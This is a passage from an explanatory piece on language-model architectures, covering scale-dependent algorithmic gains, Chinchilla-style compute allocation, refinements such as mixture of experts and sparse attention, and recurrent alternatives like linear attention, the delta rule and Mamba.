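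Earlier evidence on scaling exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. But in 2022 Bansal and colleagues found that Transformers and LSTM-Transformer hybrids improved at about the same rate with more data. The results of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI are consistent with a gap that widens with scale. Their LSTMs fell behind Transformers mainly on tokens far into a text, and small models of either kind may be too weak to predict those tokens well.

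### Why small improvements don't multiply

The Transformer has also gained many refinements since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested four of them, in normalisation, position encoding, the feed-forward layer and the learning-rate schedule. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one refinement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The extra compute ranged from less than 5% to 87%, and multiplying the four factors gives a combined 3.55-fold increase.

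However, putting back all four old parts at once reduced the gain by a factor of only 1.33. The step from the LSTM to this old-style Transformer was a gain of about 6 times, which multiplied by 1.33 gives the measured total of 7.9. Based on the separate tests, one would have expected a factor of 3.55 instead of 1.33, and a total gain of 21.7.

Refinements that depend on each other can produce this result. Suppose two refinements halve the compute when a model has both and do nothing when it has only one. Removing either one doubles the compute, so multiplying the results of the separate tests gives a factor of 4, but removing both still only doubles the compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing a single refinement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T.

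The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The factor of 1.33 comes from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the penalty for using the four old parts was a factor of 2.7, not very far below 3.55. Still, adding up the gains that researchers claim for their own refinements is likely to overstate the total, because Gundlach and colleagues found that papers that introduce a method report larger gains for it than later comparisons do.

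### A large gain without a new architecture

One of the two large gains in their account came from a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so for a fixed C a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and they trained a model, Chinchilla, on that basis.

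Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a Transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

If this formula is correct, one can compare the two recommendations directly. For a budget of 10²³ operations they give:

| Recommendation | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 222 billion | 75 billion | 2.12 |
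| Hoffmann and colleagues | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.01 |

A developer who followed the second recommendation could reach a loss of 2.12 with about 1.4 × 10²² operations, a gain of about 7. The gain grows with scale even though the architecture stays the same. At 10²⁰ operations, the same calculation gives a gain of only 1.2, because the two recommendations are nearly equivalent at that scale.

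The estimated size of the gain depends on which formula one trusts. Ho and colleagues compared the losses predicted by the 2020 and 2022 formulas and found a gain of a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the 2022 formula holds everywhere, which gives a gain of a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴ operations.

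Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated their 2020 recommendation from small experiments, but developers followed it in much larger runs. GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, close to what the recommendation implied. Later researchers traced the recommendation's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to details such as not counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors.

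### From 7.9 to 3,360

To compare their results with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of the largest models in 2023, about 1.1 × 10²² operations on the trend they use. There, the fitted curve for the modern Transformer gives a loss of about 2.7. On the LSTM's curve, the same loss takes about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3,360 times as many.

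Of the total factor of 3,360, the four refinements contribute 1.33, and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens contributes about 3.5 at this scale. That leaves a factor of roughly 700 for replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style Transformer. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which included another factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design in which each token activates only part of the network.

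The estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the other total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the difference. The comparison shouldn't carry much weight, since both totals are extrapolations and nobody has observed a gain of either size.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments end at around 10¹⁷ operations, about five powers of ten below the 2023 figure. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total changes if the true difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured. With the LSTM's curve fixed at its measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. Changing only the exponent gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but this is a less fair test because it also shifts the curve away from the measured losses.

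Tuning is probably a bigger worry than the fit. The LSTM's settings came mostly from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned LSTMs on small text collections. These included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising the text. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about eight times as much, which equals the whole gap to the Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

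The LSTM also had only one layer. A two-layer version did worse in their tests, so one layer was a reasonable choice at that size, but it is much less reasonable at 10²² operations, where that layer would be enormous. Google's 2016 translation system was already far deeper and also used attention. Training also passed the LSTM's gradient back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limits what it can learn about distant words. On the other hand, the texts were only 128 tokens long, which should favour an LSTM.

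The 2017 translation results suggest that the baseline was too weak. They imply a gain of at least a factor of 5 to 7 over recurrent systems, while the fitted curves imply a factor of about 77 at similar compute. Some of the difference comes from the task, and the 5 to 7 is only a minimum. But the translation figures are based on GPU time, which should make an LSTM look worse than the arithmetic counts that Gundlach and colleagues use. A well-designed recurrent network would therefore likely have trailed the Transformer by much less than a factor of 3,360 in 2023, though probably by more than in 2017.

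### Judging new designs from small experiments

If gains can depend on scale, a small experiment can lead researchers to reject a good design. With the earlier exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a new design that needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations would match it at about 3 × 10¹⁹ and have a gain of 5 at 10²³. Most researchers would drop it after seeing the result at 10¹⁸. Sanderson and colleagues saw the start of such a pattern when they trained nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT, at two sizes. Methods that they expected to help only at large scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no effect on the larger ones. Methods that they expected to help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5.

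The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a design that wins at small scale may have the lower exponent. Comparing the designs at a single size can't reveal either mistake, so researchers have to train both at several sizes and retune each one every time. Even then, the forecast is rough. In the example, the gain grows 10-fold over the next 100,000-fold increase in compute if the old design's exponent is 0.08, but 18-fold if it is 0.075 and 6-fold if it is 0.085.

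The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Transformers seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because developers train them with more compute and the gap widens with scale, but the same models may show no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most of what looks like algorithmic progress over time may come from growth in compute. Forethought's August 2026 response, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, counts this pattern as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

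A proposed successor should be compared with a well-tuned current Transformer, and a claimed gain means little without the compute at which it was measured. Suppose a new design has a gain of 1.3 at 10¹⁸ operations and an exponent of 0.100, compared with the modern Transformer's 0.093. Its gain would be about 2.9 by 10²³ operations. If the exponents were equal, the gain would still be 1.3. A test at 10¹⁸ operations alone would give the same result in both cases.

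## What has changed inside the Transformer since 2017?

Developers have made many more changes than the four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The table compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model (one with published parameters) that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025.

| Part | GPT-2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
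| Activation in the feed-forward layer | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Position | A learned vector added to each token | A rotation of queries and keys |
| Keys and values | Separate for every head | Stored in compressed form |
| Feed-forward layer | One network, always active | 8 of 256 networks, plus one that always runs |
| Tokens compared | All earlier tokens | Up to 2,048 selected ones |
| Residual path | Plain sum | Plain sum |

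Only the last row is the same for both models, and some newer models have changed that too. But a block in either model is still an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

### Normalisation, activation and position

The 2017 Transformer used LayerNorm. RMSNorm skips LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square, which takes less computation and fewer learned parameters. Where to normalise is less settled. Most models normalise before each layer, which gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training, according to a 2020 finding that Raschka cites. But OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises after each layer, and Google's Gemma 3 does both. Some models also normalise the queries and keys to keep the attention scores from growing too large, which is also why Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d.

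The feed-forward layer of 2017 set negative numbers to zero, and GPT-2's GELU is a smoother version of that rule. SwiGLU computes two projections of the input instead and multiplies them entry by entry:

FeedForward(x) = W₃ (swish(W₁ x) × W₂ x)

Here swish(z) = z × σ(z), and one projection gates the other, much as in an LSTM. The case for SwiGLU is mostly empirical. Models that use it reach a lower loss with the same amount of compute.

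Position needs its own mechanism because the attention formula treats the earlier tokens as an unordered set. GPT-2 learned one vector for each of 1,024 positions, so it had nothing to add at position 1,025. Rotary position encoding, now the usual method, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair, as a point in the plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query stands at position m and a key at position n, one pair contributes

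|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to their score, where φ is the angle between the two before rotation and θ is the rotation per position. Only the distance m − n matters. With θ = 0.1, two tokens three places apart differ by 0.3 radians whether they stand at positions 2 and 5 or at 1,002 and 1,005. Each pair has its own θ, so some pairs register small distances and others large ones.

A few models leave position encoding out of some layers. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, omits the rotation in every fourth layer. This is possible because the mask lets the first token attend only to itself and the tenth to ten tokens. The share of attention that falls on any one early token therefore tends to shrink along the text, and later layers can infer position from it. Developers hope this helps models handle texts longer than those they were trained on.

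### A smaller key-value cache

In grouped-query attention, several heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. The earlier estimate of about 330 KB per token for a 70-billion-parameter model already includes this saving. Llama models of that size have 64 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values. With 64 sets, the cache for a million tokens would take about 2.6 TB.

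Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses a matrix to shorten each token's vector and stores only the short vector. Other matrices expand it into keys and values when the model processes later tokens, which requires an extra multiplication. In DeepSeek's own tests, as Raschka reports them, grouped-query attention did somewhat worse than the original attention, and latent attention did slightly better. Both methods shrink the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

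### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward layer with many feed-forward networks and runs only a few of them for each token. A small matrix, the router, turns the token's vector into one score per expert. The program keeps the experts with the highest scores, uses a softmax to convert those scores into weights that sum to one, runs the chosen experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the program keeps two, the first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the other two are not run.

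Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that it picks often receives more training, improves and attracts still more tokens, while others stay nearly untrained. Early designs added a penalty for uneven use to the loss. DeepSeek-V3 instead gives each expert a bias, which is lowered after a training step if the expert received too many tokens and raised if it received too few. The biases affect which experts are chosen but not how their outputs are weighted. In the example, a bias of −1.2 on the first expert and +0.6 on the third changes the ranking scores to 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and −1.0. The second and third experts therefore run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38 computed from their original scores.

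This is why developers quote two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes a model that uses a smaller share, about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters. It selects 10 of 512 experts per token and always runs one more. The amount of computation depends on the active count, but memory must hold all the parameters because the next token may need any expert.

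Large mixture-of-experts models can also fail in ways that small ones do not. In a preliminary run at Yandex, the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss suddenly jumped. Smaller models had not shown this problem, but it reappeared in a model with the original width and fewer layers. Yandex fixed it by adding an extra penalty on large outputs. Replacing the penalty for uneven use of experts with biases did not stop the instability, but Yandex kept the biases because they improved benchmark scores.

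### Sparse attention

Sparse attention compares each token with only a selected part of the earlier text. In mid-2023 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who keeps a long bibliography of proposals for more efficient attention, concluded that none had superseded the standard Transformer beyond a few niches. That conclusion is now out of date, at least for sparse attention.

The simplest version is a sliding window, which compares each token only with its nearest predecessors. Gemma 3 uses a window of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers and full attention in the sixth. For a token with 100,000 predecessors, six layers then need about 105,000 comparisons per head instead of 600,000. The full-attention layers limit the saving to a factor of six. A token can also attend directly to a relevant sentence 5,000 tokens back only in every sixth layer. Google found little loss of quality, but Mistral,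 which had used windows earlier, seems to have dropped them in Mistral Small 3.1. Raschka speculates that ordinary attention lets that model run faster code.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects by content. For each new token t and each earlier token s, a small network, the indexer, computes

score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

where the weights wⱼ and the short queries qⱼ come from token t and the short key k from token s. The main attention layer then works only on the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of them.

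The indexer has to learn which tokens the main attention would have attended to. DeepSeek started from an existing model with full attention, froze everything except the new indexers, and trained them for 1,000 steps to match the distribution of that model's attention weights (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). It then switched on the selection and trained the whole network on another 944 billion tokens. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor on DeepSeek's benchmarks and scored four points higher on an independent long-text test. The comparison is fairly clean because the attention was the only architectural change, although the new model also had the extra training.

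Computation still grows quadratically with context length because the indexer scores every earlier token in every layer. Each comparison takes little compute, since the indexer uses few heads, short vectors and 8-bit numbers, but at long contexts the scoring becomes a significant part of attention's total compute, according to *IndexCache* (2026). The cache doesn't shrink either, because any stored token might be among the next 2,048 the indexer selects. The method has spread nonetheless, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists three versions of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the models that use it.

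### The residual path

The plain residual sum has lasted longest. Layer 30 receives the original token vector plus the outputs of the 29 layers before it, all with a weight of 1. The sum still contains information from layer 3, but layer 30 cannot read it separately, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains. The sum also grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks.

Hyper-connections replace the single running vector with several, stacked here as the rows of a matrix X. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, write one layer as

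h = r X

X′ = M X + w f(h)

The row r sets how much the layer reads from each stream, the column w sets how much of its output f(h) it writes to each, and M mixes the streams. With one stream and r = M = w = 1, this is the ordinary residual connection. The signal passes through one matrix M per layer, and a long product of these matrices can explode or vanish, as in a recurrent network. A constrained version, mHC, therefore requires the entries of M to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, so that mixing redistributes the signal without amplifying it.

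Attention residuals, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, apply attention across layers instead of tokens. Each layer compares a learned query with the normalised outputs of all earlier layers and takes a softmax-weighted average of those outputs instead of their sum. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so in practice developers sum the outputs within each group of layers and attend to the group totals. Yandex uses groups of four Transformer blocks.

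Qin and colleagues trained several versions at different sizes and found that, at equal loss, mHC reduces training compute by a factor of 1.30 relative to the plain sum, and attention residuals reduce it by 1.35. They claim a factor of 1.58 for their own method, so they had little reason to overstate the savings from the other two. Yandex also saw a lower loss with attention residuals, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, both at the scale of a trillion parameters.

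### Two tests of many changes at once

Most proposed modifications are never adopted in large models. Narang, Chung and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They reimplemented many published modifications in one codebase, using a Transformer with 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, held either the parameter count or the number of operations about constant.

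"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" (2021) found that most changes to the Transformer brought no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants it lists, 15 ended with a lower loss than the original Transformer's 1.838, and only eight beat it by more than 1%. Five of those eight put a gate in the feed-forward layer, as SwiGLU does (1.789). The other three (two forms of mixture of experts, at 1.785 and 1.758, and a large lookup memory) add many parameters but use few of them per token. None of the eight alters attention, and the two variants that replaced self-attention with convolutions did worse than the original, at 1.99 and 2.05. RMSNorm lowered the loss slightly, to 1.821, and trained about 5% faster.

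Narang and colleagues considered whether they had implemented the ideas badly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed the implementations. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. This lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same point in training. Their preferred explanation was that gains often depend on details of the original code and do not carry over. The test has held up well, since gated activations, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts are now common in open models.

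Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas. They added 19 changes, one or two at a time, to a model with 1.2 billion parameters that already had SwiGLU, rotary encoding and grouped-query attention, and scored each model on 12 benchmarks. Only two changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With one, a different placement of the normalisation, the model failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points over a baseline of 48.3.

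Their results conflict with the evidence on the residual path. Hyper-connections lowered the score by 2 points at the smaller size and broke down at the larger one, and attention residuals lowered it by 6 to 7 points at both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these methods may need much larger models. But scale seems an incomplete explanation, because Yandex's smallest test models were not far above 3 billion parameters. The code and training settings are more likely causes. Zhao and colleagues omitted part of the original mixing from their version of hyper-connections and did no tuning for individual methods. If those are the causes, this is another case of the problem Narang and colleagues described, except that researchers would be discarding a useful change rather than publishing a useless one.

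The gain test compares designs by loss, but two designs with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in use. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark performance by 16 points. Neither study provides much evidence about sparse attention, whose benefits appear on long texts, because Narang and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 tokens and Zhao and colleagues on 1,024.

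### Refinements or a new architecture?

The case for calling today's network a new architecture rests on how differently it runs. Late in a long text, DeepSeek-V3.2 attends to under 2% of the earlier tokens and uses under 6% of its parameters, while GPT-2 used all of both. The combined gains may also be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.33 to 2.7 for four old refinements, and earlier estimated 2 for mixture of experts. Multiplying these by Qin and colleagues' 1.3 for the residual path gives between 3.5 and 7, close to the minimum of 5 to 7 that the 2017 translation results imply for the Transformer itself. But the product is probably too high, because improvements of this kind overlap.

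The case for refinement seems stronger. Developers could make each of these changes separately and keep the rest of the block. DeepSeek even introduced sparse attention into a model it had already trained, whereas further training could not have turned an LSTM into a Transformer. Attention also still serves the same function. Grouped-query attention, latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention all keep an entry for each earlier token and retrieve from those entries with weights based on queries and keys. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued 59 model releases and found that designs are becoming more varied, but that the strongest open models still use this kind of retrieval.

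Architecture also accounts for only part of recent progress. When Yandex retrained its model in stages, better data raised the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 67.0, and the architectural changes that followed raised it to 68.6. Yandex calls the model a Transformer, but 36 of its 48 attention layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so its label is not much help in deciding whether the model still counts as one.

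## How do recurrent and linear-attention alternatives work?

The 36 linear-attention layers in Yandex's model go back to a small change in the attention formula. If one drops the softmax and weights each value by its raw score, the dot product of query and key, the output for token t is

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ)

where the sum runs over every token i up to t. The query now enters every term in the same way, so it can move outside the sum:

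oₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The expression v kᵀ stands for a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Since the matrix S does not involve the query, a program can build it up one token at a time and discard the old keys and values:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

Softmax attention can't be reordered this way because it uses the exponential of k · q. A dot product between one vector computed from k and another computed from q can equal this exponential for all k and q only if the vectors have infinitely many dimensions.

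For "the cat sat", with the made-up vectors used earlier, the memory after "sat" is the matrix with rows (15, 5) and (5, 25). Multiplying it by the query (1, 2) gives (25, 55), and dividing by the sum of the three scores, 8, gives (3.1, 6.9), compared with (2.3, 7.7) from softmax. "Cat" still contributes most, but its weight is 0.50 instead of 0.62, because the exponential in softmax enlarges differences between scores.

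Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues derived this form of attention in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). They kept the division by the sum of the scores and passed queries and keys through a function that returns only positive numbers, so no weight could be negative. Many later designs drop the division because it can make the computation numerically unstable, as Yang, Wang and colleagues note in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024).

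The layer is now a recurrent network whose hidden state is the matrix S. For a head with vectors of 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens combined. Neither the size of S nor the computation per token grows with the length of the text.

Linear attention's update is older than the Transformer. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks with "fast weights", in which one network changes the weights of another while reading a sequence. At each step, the first network produces two vectors and adds their product, a matrix like v kᵀ, to the second network's weights. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention does the same, apart from the division. Schmidhuber had a personal stake in this finding, but the equations match. Researchers now class the update as recurrent,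 although one of his early papers, cited in the review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), calls fast weights "an alternative to recurrent nets" in its subtitle.

### The delta rule

Adding every new pair to the memory gives wrong results when a key comes up again. Suppose the values are single numbers, and a program stores 5 under a key k of length 1 and later stores 7 under the same key, as when a character in a story moves from room 5 to room 7. The memory is then 5kᵀ + 7kᵀ, and reading it with k returns 12 instead of 7. Dividing by the sum of the scores gives 6, which is also wrong. Full attention would also return 6 if the two keys were identical, but in practice they differ, at least in position, and the cache holds both entries, so a query can give the later one more weight.

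The delta rule writes an error instead of a value. The program first reads what the memory already holds under the new key, S k, and then adds only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The write strength β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. With β = 1, the first write adds 5 to the empty memory. The second write adds 7 − 5 = 2, so reading with k returns 7. With β = 0.5 for the second write, reading with k would return 6.

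Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. When a linear-attention model uses the rule to update its memory S, each write is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|S k − v|², so the correction is zero if S already returns the value v for the key k. Plain linear attention adds the full value every time.

The delta rule corrects only the association it is writing. If a model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 7 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), plain addition returns 9.2 for the first key and 10 for the second. The delta rule returns exactly 7 for the second key, but it now returns 7.4 for the first instead of 5. This interference becomes unavoidable once a text contains more associations than the keys have dimensions.

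Schlag and colleagues tested both rules on sequences of 40 key-value pairs drawn from only 20 keys, so many keys changed value. The additive rule failed and the delta rule did much better. On Wikipedia articles, at 40 million parameters, perplexity was 38.3 for linear attention, 35.5 with the delta rule and 34.1 for a Transformer. The delta rule thus closed two thirds of the gap, but it closed less than half at 90 million parameters. The difference between the rules was larger when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next, with the additive model's perplexity rising above 260 while the delta rule's was 29.4.

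### Forgetting

Because it edits one association at a time, the delta rule is slow to clear the memory when a text changes subject. The simplest remedy is a forget gate like the LSTM's, a number α between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole matrix:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

This gate shrinks every association by the same factor, including those that the model still needs. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two mechanisms. Their Gated DeltaNet first decays the memory and then corrects what remains:

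Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

In one test, models with 1.3 billion parameters had to retrieve a number hidden in a long text. In texts of 4,000 tokens, the model with only the delta rule succeeded in 18.6% of cases, the model with only a gate in 56.2%, and the model with both in 92.2%. But when the hidden item was a pass key in a text of 8,000 tokens, the model with only the delta rule scored 98.8% and the model with both scored 91.8%, so the gate may sometimes discard useful information.

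Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI introduced in 2025, makes the gate finer. It has a separate decay factor for each channel, meaning each entry of the key and the matching column of S. With these factors on the diagonal of a matrix D, the update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ kₜ) kₜᵀ

If a row of the memory is (7.4, 3.2) and the gates are 1 and 0.5, the row becomes (7.4, 1.6) before the correction. One channel can therefore keep its content for thousands of tokens while another loses it within a sentence. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the gates are equal.

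Finer gates seem to help, although the tests are small. Cerruti and colleagues compared these designs at 350 million parameters. Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss, and a network built only from Gated DeltaNet layers trained fastest. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) describes a newer variant that gates both reading and writing. Of four versions with 340 million parameters, the one with per-channel values for both gates had the lowest perplexity. Gated DeltaNet-2 splits the write strength β into two gates, one for how much old content to erase and one for how much new content to write.

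### State-space models

State-space models arrive at nearly the same formula from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. They start from a state h that changes continuously in response to an input x:

dh/dt = A h + B x

y = Cᵀ h

A determines how the state h changes by itself, B determines how the input x affects the state, and C determines how the output y depends on the state. In a leaking water tank, for example, h is the water level, B x is the inflow, and A is negative because a fuller tank leaks faster.

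Since text arrives in separate tokens, a program has to convert the equation into steps of some length Δ. For a state with a single number and a rate a, the usual result is

hₜ = e^(aΔ) hₜ₋₁ + Δ B xₜ

With a = −0.1 and Δ = 1, the state keeps about 90% of its content at each token and loses half of it after about seven tokens. A real state has many numbers, which can decay at different rates, so some can retain information for much longer than others.

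S4 (2022), an influential early model of this kind, used a slightly different conversion. More importantly, each S4 layer used the same A, B, C and Δ for every token, so it decayed its state by the same amount at a character's name as at a comma.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes Δ, B and C from the current token, an idea they called selection. If a = −1, a token with Δ = 0.01 leaves 99% of the state in place and enters with a weight of 0.01, while a token with Δ = 3 leaves 5% and enters with a weight of 3. Δ therefore controls both how much of the state is kept and how strongly the token is added, which an LSTM controls with separate forget and input gates.

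Mamba-2 (2024) uses the same decay rate for all the state's numbers within a head, so the decay at each token is one factor α. If the inputs to a head form a vector x, its state is a matrix, and in the notation of linear attention the update is

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜ Bₜᵀ

This is linear attention with a forget gate, where B is the key, the scaled input is the value and C is the query. Without the decay, the formula is plain linear attention. The simplification made training faster but somewhat reduced quality. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mamba-2 performs worse than the original Mamba when both use the same amount of compute to run.

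Mamba-3 can rotate its state. The layer treats the state's numbers as pairs, each a point in the plane, and turns every pair by an angle that depends on the token. This helps with tasks such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The layer can turn a pair by 180 degrees at every 1 and not turn it at 0, so the pair's final direction gives the answer. Decay with positive factors alone can only shrink the state. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, found that Mamba-3 scored 100% on this task, on a scale where guessing scores about zero. It scored 3% to 4% when the angle was fixed or the rotation was removed.

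The benefit for ordinary text is less clear. In Liang and Song's experiments, rotation raised the average score on a set of long-text tasks from 10.6 to 13.2 at 444 million parameters but made no real difference at 187 million. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) added rotation to Kimi Delta Attention by allowing gates down to −1 and write strengths up to 2. A gate of −1 reflects the memory along one channel, a write strength of 2 reflects it along the key, and the two reflections together make a rotation. At 1.3 billion parameters, the version with rotation modelled language about as well as the original.

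Mamba-3 also improves the conversion into steps by using the previous token's input as well as the current one. When a recurrent layer generates text, the processor spends much of its time waiting for the state to arrive from memory. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Kimi Delta Attention needs about 7d² arithmetic operations per token and head against 8d² bytes of memory traffic, which leaves a modern chip mostly idle. Mamba-3 reduces this idle time by processing several inputs against the same state, so it does up to four times as much arithmetic as Mamba-2 in about the same time. It also reaches the same perplexity as Mamba-2 with half the state.

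### One family of designs

Most of these designs differ only in how they treat the old memory. Here S is the memory before the update, and D is a diagonal matrix with one decay factor per channel.

| Design | New memory | How old content fades |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + v kᵀ | Not at all |
| RetNet | γ S + v kᵀ | At a fixed rate |
| Mamba-2 | α S + v kᵀ | At a rate set by each token |
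| xLSTM | f S + i v kᵀ | Through a forget gate, with a separate input gate |
| RWKV-6 | S D + v kᵀ | At a separate rate for each channel |
| DeltaNet | S + β (v − S k) kᵀ | When a similar key returns |
| Gated DeltaNet | α S + β (v − α S k) kᵀ | Both through a gate and when a similar key returns |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S D + β (v − S D k) kᵀ | The same, with a gate for each channel |

RetNet is the simplest step beyond linear attention because its decay does not depend on the text. RWKV is a long-running series of recurrent models whose seventh version added a correction similar to the delta rule. The row for xLSTM describes its matrix-memory layer, which revises the LSTM by replacing the vector of cells with a matrix.

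Two other well-known designs don't fit the table. Griffin alternates recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, so it is a hybrid. Hyena uses long convolutions instead of a recurrence. In figures that Yang, Wang and colleagues compiled, Hyena averaged 66.0 on six artificial tasks that test skills such as copying and recall, compared with 74.5 for a Transformer, 71.8 for DeltaNet and 69.3 for Mamba.

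### Training a recurrence in parallel

An LSTM has to process a training text one token at a time because each gate depends on the previous hidden state. In the newer designs, the gates, keys and values depend only on the current token's vector, which is available for all tokens at once. Above the first layer, this vector contains information about the earlier text, so the gates can still respond to context.

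The update is also linear in the old memory, which allows a program to merge steps. Take a memory of one number, hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Two updates in a row give

h₂ = (a₂ a₁) h₀ + (a₂ b₁ + b₂)

Two updates combine into one of the same form, with a new a and b. One processor can merge the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while others merge those for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Two more rounds cover all eight tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens needs about ten rounds. An LSTM applies the functions σ and tanh between steps, so two of its steps do not reduce to one of the same form.

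This method, called a parallel scan, has to store a copy of the memory for each token. That is feasible for Mamba's small state but takes a lot of space when the memory is a large matrix. Linear attention can instead go back to the original order of operations and compute all the scores k · q in one large matrix multiplication, which is fast on a GPU but takes work quadratic in the sequence length.

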